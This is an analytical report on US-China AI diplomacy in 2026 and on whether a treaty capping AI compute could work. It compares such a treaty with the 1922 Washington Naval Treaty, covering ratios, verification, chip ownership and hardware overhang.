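Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence." The next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet also announced a channel for incidents but did not define "incident."

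The Chinese government's account said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control." Lonergan (2026) quotes both statements in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* and calls these steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals avoid misunderstandings. She concludes that they are not arms control because they restrain neither country and include no verification.

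The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. It calls for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits of AI models. But it does not legally bind its signatories, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. The main new agreement on AI concerned military operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This broadened a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

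Xi also asked in Shenzhen for joint work on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), they left their disputes over chips unresolved and planned to meet again in Miami in December.

### A mutual deal, a longer lead or no limits

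Peter Salib, writing with Simon Goldstein, starts from the premise that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that the United States should seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get it. The offer matters as much as the threat, because with the threat alone China would come second whether it agreed to slow down or refused.

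The argument also assumes that throttling would hurt, and there is evidence that it would. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a main constraint, and that an executive at one large Chinese company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge." On the other hand, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If so, threatening to withhold chips would be less effective.

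Another group wants a longer American lead before serious talks. Mahmood describes their reasoning, which has three steps:

1. China makes only about 4 percent as much AI compute as the United States, and gets most of what it uses from smuggled or rented American chips.
2. Closing those channels would therefore widen the American lead, which some estimates put at six to twelve months, by up to two years.
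3. China would then prefer a deal soon to a more lopsided one later.

Anthropic similarly thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks would go best if the country had a large advantage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, also recommends extending the lead to gain leverage and time to manage the risks. The extra time matters to people who want the United States to slow down. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, explains that they think the country can risk slowing down only if export controls slow China as well.

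Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and others dispute the second step. They would rather keep China dependent on American chips than push it to make its own.

The third step looks weakest, because it requires China to believe that it will keep falling behind.

Trump has a simpler objection. Ferguson recounts that he told reporters in May that the United States was leading and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that." Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance." But freezing both countries' chips at current levels would preserve the American lead in hardware, so an opponent of that limit has to argue that China would cheat or that the United States would otherwise pull further ahead.

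Chinese statements show both interest in safety talks and suspicion of American motives. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. None of these statements specifies what share of compute China would accept.

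### How large is the gap?

The published estimates compare different things:

| Published | What the estimate compares | Basis | United States to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, by TPP | Company roadmaps | 25:1 |
| May 2026 | Compute available to each country if US controls tighten | A study cited by Anthropic | about 11:1 |
| December 2026 | Compute installed in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | Rhodium Group's scenario with looser controls | 7:1 |
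| December 2026 | The same, 2027 | Rhodium Group's scenario with strict enforcement | 12:1 |

The first ratio is the highest because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. It also compares only two companies and leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The earlier estimates of three to one and a little over five to one counted chips and large clusters.

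Anthropic attributes the eleven-to-one figure to another study and makes it conditional on stronger American restrictions, though it is often cited as Anthropic's own projection. Because the figure is a forecast for one policy, a negotiator shouldn't treat it as a measurement of what the two countries have now.

Rhodium Group's estimates diverge further by 2030. With looser controls, the American advantage falls to 5:1 or 3:1, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. With strict enforcement, it could range from 5:1 to 17:1.

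### Three ways to set the shares

Suppose the ratio is 11:1 and, in round numbers chosen for illustration, the United States has 11 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million.

| Rule | US allowance (millions) | Chinese allowance (millions) | Immediate US cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze existing stocks | 11 | 1 | None |
| Equal ceiling at the American level | 11 | 11 | None |
| Equal ceiling at the midpoint | 6 | 6 | 45% |
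| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| Converge over four years | 11 | 1, rising to 11 | None |

Under a freeze, both countries would give up growth, but China would also give up the chance to catch up. It would have 9 percent of the American stock of compute, compared with the 60 percent that Japan accepted in capital ships. Its share would depend heavily on the date of the freeze. If strict enforcement doubled the gap from 6:1 to 12:1, as in Rhodium Group's scenario, a freeze after that would halve China's share. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips on order, much as Hughes had to decide how to count unfinished ships.

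Capability could still grow under a freeze on chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, China's million chips could do as much after about 2.2 years as 11 million can today, although American chips would also have become more productive.

An equal ceiling resembles the common upper limit that Japan proposed in 1934. Its effect depends on the level. At 11 million chips each, the United States would give up only growth and its claim to a permanent lead. China would gain the right to ten million more chips, but it couldn't use that right soon unless the United States sold it chips or Chinese factories expanded enormously. At 6 million each, the world total would stay the same and the United States would have to switch off 5 million chips.

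A cut of that size has a precedent. In 1921 Hughes offered to give up 63 percent of the capital-ship tonnage that the United States had built or was building. But nearly three-quarters of that tonnage was in unfinished ships, while the chips in this example are already in use and generating revenue.

Convergence would let China's allowance grow while the American one stayed fixed. To reach equality in four years, the Chinese allowance would have to grow by about 82 percent a year:

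| Years after signing | Chinese allowance (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 11:1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6:1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.3:1 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 1.8:1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 1:1 |

China would accept a temporary disadvantage, and the United States would give up its lead in stages. This fits Salib's premise best, because he says China objects to being second permanently. The parties could make each increase depend on a successful inspection, or stop at Japan's 60 percent, which would require growth of about 60 percent a year.

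Convergence between the two countries' allowances would be hard to sustain because their incentives would change over time. China would have good reason to comply in the early stages, while its allowance was rising, but the United States would be tempted to leave before the last stages. If China still depended on American chips, Washington could also stop the convergence by refusing to sell them. The 1922 treaty provided for only a slight convergence, with Japan's battleship tonnage due to rise from 57 to 60 percent of the American total over twenty years.

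### Do only equals sign?

Mahmood argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came about either when the countries were already at overall parity or when the weaker one decided to lock in a disadvantage because it couldn't win the competition. He cites the START treaties, which set identical limits on American and Russian warheads.

His claim as worded doesn't cover the Washington treaty, which had five parties, but the treaty is still a good test of his reasoning. The United States and Japan were not equals in 1922. Japan accepted 60 percent largely for the second reason, since Kato Tomosaburo had concluded that his country couldn't compete with American industry. So the simple version of the claim, that only equal powers sign agreements, is wrong, but the fuller version fits Japan fairly well.

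Mahmood also says that no agreement between unequal states has ever made the leader give up its overall advantage or constrained the other state's development of a critical technology. The Washington treaty is a counterexample, at least if agreements among more than two countries count. Japan gave up most of a program to build the most important warships of the day, and Britain, which had the largest fleet, accepted equality with the United States.

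Expecting to lose a naval race was not enough to bring Japan into the treaty. Kato Kanji knew, as his chief did, that America was far richer, but he still opposed the ratio. His chief could defend it partly because Japan also got the freeze on Pacific bases and the right to keep the battleship *Mutsu*.

Japan's decision is thus evidence that a weaker power may accept a moderate disadvantage if it gets compensation and expects to do worse without a deal. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept 11:1. China's expectations are also harder to predict than Japan's were. If Chinese leaders expect their chip industry to grow slowly and the gap to reach 17:1 by 2030, an early deal could appeal to them even on poor terms. If they expect 5:1 by then, they would do better to wait than to freeze the ratio at 11:1.

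## Where the naval and compute cases match and where they differ

The United States and China could agree on a ratio and still find it hard to keep. The difficulty would depend partly on what they limited. The table compares capital ships with AI compute on seven properties.

| Property | Capital ships, 1922 | AI compute, 2026 | Keeping a compute cap, compared with a tonnage cap |
|---|---|---|---|
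| Visibility | Hard to hide, with an obvious purpose | Large sites are easy to see, but their use isn't | Harder |
| Build time | About three years | 22 to 42 months for a data center, hours to months for a training run | Similar for a limit on chips, harder for a limit on training |
| Owners | Five governments | Mostly companies in two countries | Easier to negotiate, harder to enforce at home |
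| Civilian use | None | Mostly commercial | Harder |
| Dividing or renting | Impossible | Routine | Harder, though small leaks matter less |
| Life of the measure | At least fourteen years | A few years for a fixed training limit | Harder |
| Value of a small lead | Modest | Disputed | Harder if a lead could be decisive |

### Finding, counting and building

Robert Farley, who teaches at the University of Kentucky, writes in 19FortyFive's *Asia’s Arms Race* that the Washington treaty benefited greatly because battleships are easy to define and hard to hide. A large data center is also hard to hide, but a single chip isn't, and inspectors would have to find millions of them.

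A chip's speed is much easier to establish than a ship's weight. Nvidia publishes the specifications of the H100, and an inspector can read the model number. Naval attachés could count Italy's cruisers but couldn't tell that the *Gorizia* was nearly 1,700 tons over the treaty limit. A government that wanted to cheat on a compute cap would therefore do better to hide chips than to misstate their speed, unless it designed its own chips. Inspectors who found hidden chips would still have to learn what the chips were being used for.

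R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because it is nearly impossible to count a model's parameters in a way that tracks its capability. This is a fair objection to counting parameters, but the treaty proposals count chips and FLOP. Training compute is a better guide to capability than parameter count because it also reflects how much data a model was trained on.

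How much warning countries get when another quits the treaty depends on what the treaty limits. If it limits each country's stock of chips, a country that quits has to build new data centers, which takes about as long as building a battleship did. If it limits training runs, the chips are already in place. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in about seven hours, which would leave the other side no time to build anything in response.

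### Owners, customers and tenants

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States and China had almost 90 percent of advanced AI clusters in 2025, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the world's compute. This is an advantage over the 1922 naval treaty, which required five governments to agree.

Navies owned their battleships, while companies own most AI chips. Ferguson thinks about five companies are in the AI race, though there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Kato Kanji could fight the naval treaties from inside the government, but he couldn't build his own battleship. Companies can also try to stop a cap from becoming law. Ferguson cites a report that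 one American political group opposed to AI rules raised more than $125 million in a year.

Commercial use also reverses the financial incentive, because finance ministers in 1922 had good reason to welcome a treaty that saved money but would now have reason to oppose a cap on chips that earn it. Farley points out that Britain, Japan, France and Italy had severe economic problems after the First World War, and that the likely rivals in the Pacific today have nothing comparable. The Washington delegates did face one technology with large commercial uses, the airplane, and they left it unlimited.

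Leaders may also feel less urgency about capping compute. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that the harms of information technologies are intangible and their uses ambiguous, which weakens the case for controls that would make a country give up its advantage. A cap on only the largest training runs would meet less resistance, because it would leave most commercial use alone.

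Chip owners can split computing power among several sites or rent it out for a few hours, which no navy could do with a battleship. The American rule on remote access therefore has to add up the computing power of linked data centers. But because compute comes in small units, a small violation is also less serious than it would have been under the naval treaty. One hidden battleship would have added a fifteenth to the full-size fleet that the treaty allowed the United States, whereas a thousand hidden H100s would add 0.1 percent to a stock of a million.

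Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think a restriction on large-scale compute can work even if some chips evade it, because a violator has to gather a great many. MIRI's proposal gives up most of this advantage by setting its limit at 16 chips.

### How long the measure lasts, and what a lead is worth

Battleship tonnage remained a tolerable measure of naval strength while the limits lasted. A fixed limit on training compute would go out of date much sooner, because better algorithms keep increasing what the same compute can do. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would allow about 6,600 times as much effective compute by the time of an eight-year review like the one in the 1922 treaty.

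Algorithmic progress would undermine a ratio less than a fixed cap. If American and Chinese developers had equally good methods, progress would raise the value of both countries' chips by the same factor and leave the balance unchanged. The ratio would become misleading only if one country's methods became better than the other's. Algorithmic progress is therefore a bigger problem for MIRI, which wants to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, than for negotiators who mainly want to preserve a balance, as Hughes did.

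A small lead in battleships mattered only if the fleets fought, and a rival usually had years to respond. In AI, a lead might grow by itself if the leading systems helped build better ones. Ferguson compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He worries that China might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC, before the United States could exploit its lead. Governments that think this way would be tempted to cheat, and would find it hard to tolerate even minor cheating by a rival.

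The atomic monopoly also gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that some American policymakers expected the monopoly to last for the foreseeable future, but that a Soviet test ended it in 1949. The United States did not turn its four years of monopoly into lasting dominance, though Ferguson attributes this partly to American self-restraint. If an AI lead is no more decisive, a compute cap could survive some cheating, as the naval limits survived the overweight cruisers.

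### Is capping AI a category error?

The strongest rejection of the comparison comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, and one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help with protein design, all on the same day. An inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries really compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg hold that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings." (A note at the end discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section with this argument, after a conversation with one of the authors.)

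Some opponents of a compute treaty expect that China would cheat while American courts would hold American companies to the terms. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China the inputs to AI without asking for its cooperation.

Other specialists share some of these doubts. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reports that its contributors collectively consider traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks).

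A compute cap limits a scarce physical input rather than trying to count or limit AI capability directly. The 1922 delegates had no way to measure sea power either, so they limited tonnage. Lamberth and Scharre give a similar example from the Cold War. Governments worried about nuclear warheads, but several treaties limited whole classes of missiles because it was easier to check for a missile than to check what it carried.

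Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on the same distinction. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips already sold. To enforce these controls, officials must track chips and decide how much computing power is too much, as the United States now does for rented chips. If officials can do that, they can count chips.

The rest of the objection is that China might cheat. That risk is serious, but it is an enforcement problem that would apply to battleships as well. Dodge and Hochberg can also fairly answer that a mutual cap, unlike export controls, would need access to Chinese data centers to work. But their evidence of weak enforcement counts against both policies. They cite fraud charges in Singapore over the destination of servers with restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking restricted chips through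 cloud services.

Capping an input instead of a capability helps only while the input stays scarce and the capability depends on it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over the main inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. The link between compute and capability could weaken sooner. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far appeared harmless, but acknowledge that better algorithms could change this.

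A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. Lamberth and Scharre note that running a model takes far less compute than training one, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked online despite the company's attempt to limit access. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that governments have controlled physical things much more successfully than software or knowledge. American export controls on encryption, for example, ultimately failed to stop the algorithms from spreading. A compute cap would control something physical, but once a model's weights were public, it would face the same problem as the encryption controls.

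The link between compute and military danger is uncertain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that compute may track specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, but presents this as a hypothesis that needs research.

### Lamberth and Scharre's conditions

Lamberth and Scharre judge arms control by whether it is desirable and whether it is feasible. Governments want to control a weapon more when it seems horrible and less when it is militarily valuable. Arms control is feasible if the rule is clear, governments can comply and verify one another's compliance, and few countries have to join.

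Lamberth and Scharre count the danger of a costly arms race as one reason limits on a weapon are desirable, and that was a powerful motive for the Washington treaty in 1922. But battleships were also valuable weapons and no more horrible than many others, which made limits on them less desirable.

Armed forces believe AI has high military value, and its worst possible harms haven't happened. Fear of losing control of AI could motivate governments to cap compute, as cost motivated them to limit navies in 1922. But in 2024 Vermeer found that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war, so governments may find them less persuasive.

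A compute cap looks better on feasibility. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, governments comply better with complete bans than with rules that allow some uses. But they note that the American and Soviet missile treaties worked despite being complicated, partly because they had only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime. A compute cap between the United States and China would have both advantages.

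Even an honest government could fail to comply. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. A government could also break a compute cap by accident if one of its companies started a training run without its knowledge. Washington and Beijing could use the channel for AI incidents they set up in September 2026 to help explain such a case, if they agreed that it counted as an incident.

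Verification is the hardest condition to meet. A government can change its software as soon as the inspectors leave, which is one reason to limit hardware instead. But inspectors who look closely enough to detect cheating may also learn secrets.

Lamberth and Scharre also warn that rules for new technologies often rest on technical details that soon change. Governments banned poison gas in projectiles before the First World War, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres. A later ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's power. But a rule based on purpose requires proof of intent, which would be at least as hard to obtain for a data center as for a convertible ship like the *Taigei*.

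Lamberth and Scharre were optimistic about compute in 2023, but they were mostly discussing how the United States could keep chips from China. That is easier than getting China to accept inspectors, so their optimism doesn't carry over directly to a treaty.

### Would progress come back in a burst?

If governments banned larger training runs for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much bigger models as soon as the ban ended. People who worry about this call it hardware overhang. They fear that a sudden jump in capability would be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers and the public would have less time to adjust to each new level.

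The size of the jump would depend on how fast chips improved. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys may double every 12 to 16 months, which would multiply it by 13 to 32 over five years. Lamberth and Scharre's slower rate, a doubling every two and a half years, would multiply it by only four. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, they would multiply the gain by a further 243 over the same five years.

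In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He sought cases where an outside event stopped progress for a time, a key input kept improving, and progress then returned in a burst to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 cost and production records and a set of 21 case studies.

The closest match was the land speed record. It stood still from 1939 to 1947 and rose little before 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It still didn't quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by fast growth, but those pauses came from technical problems within the field.

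Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon and suggested several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people move to other fields while the ban lasts. Suppliers have less reason to improve an input when one of their main customers can't use it. He still considered overhang plausible for AI, but not the most likely outcome of a pause.

A reader objected that American shipbuilding surged after the naval limits ended in 1936. Aircraft had improved greatly while navies built few ships. He calculated that the American carrier force grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-size one.

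Heninger then checked figures for the total tonnage of many countries' navies. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Bean, who writes Naval Gazing, convinced him not to trust the figures. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger found no data for the period accurate even to within a factor of two. He added that the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation. Another participant likewise said that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

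The treaty record also counts against the reader's example. In 1936 the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, so the treaty wasn't holding back its carriers. It did hold back battleships. When the limits ended, Japan went straight to a ship about twice the old maximum size. Britain couldn't make heavy guns fast enough after years of few orders. This fits Heninger's point that an industry loses capacity during a pause.

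A halt to all AI work would cut demand for chips, but a cap on training alone would let companies keep selling access to existing models. Chipmakers would still have customers and a reason to improve their products, which weakens Heninger's argument about suppliers. Overhang is therefore a more serious concern for a cap on training than his survey suggests, especially if governments let the stock of chips grow.

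### Reasoning from one case

People tend to choose the precedent that supports their policy. Ferguson starts from the Cold War and recommends a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg oppose one, stressing German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. The R Street Institute cites the Washington treaty alongside the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale, and advises the American government to hold talks but not sign any agreement.

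A larger sample of arms agreements would help, but there aren't many. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear arms agreements that required verification. Outside the nuclear field, it finds only two major ones since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

The naval agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936 involved largely the same governments, and each grew out of the one before, so they don't count as three separate tests. Japan gave notice after a depression, a constitutional crisis and the seizure of Manchuria. There is no comparable case in which Japan had a ratio of 70 percent, so nobody can say how much difference the extra 10 points would have made.

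A single case like the Washington Naval Treaty can disprove the claim that rivals never limit their most valued weapons, but it can't show how often such limits succeed. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* is also modest about his precedents. He says governments have done similar things before "to some extent," but warns his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be normal or easy.

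Japanese shipbuilders and Nvidia's engineers both designed products to fit just inside a limit, though they worked about ninety years apart and under very different kinds of rules. Since the same behavior appeared in two unrelated cases, negotiators can reasonably expect it to happen again. They have much less evidence about whether China would come to resent a lower ratio as Japan did, because no country has yet agreed to a ratio for compute.
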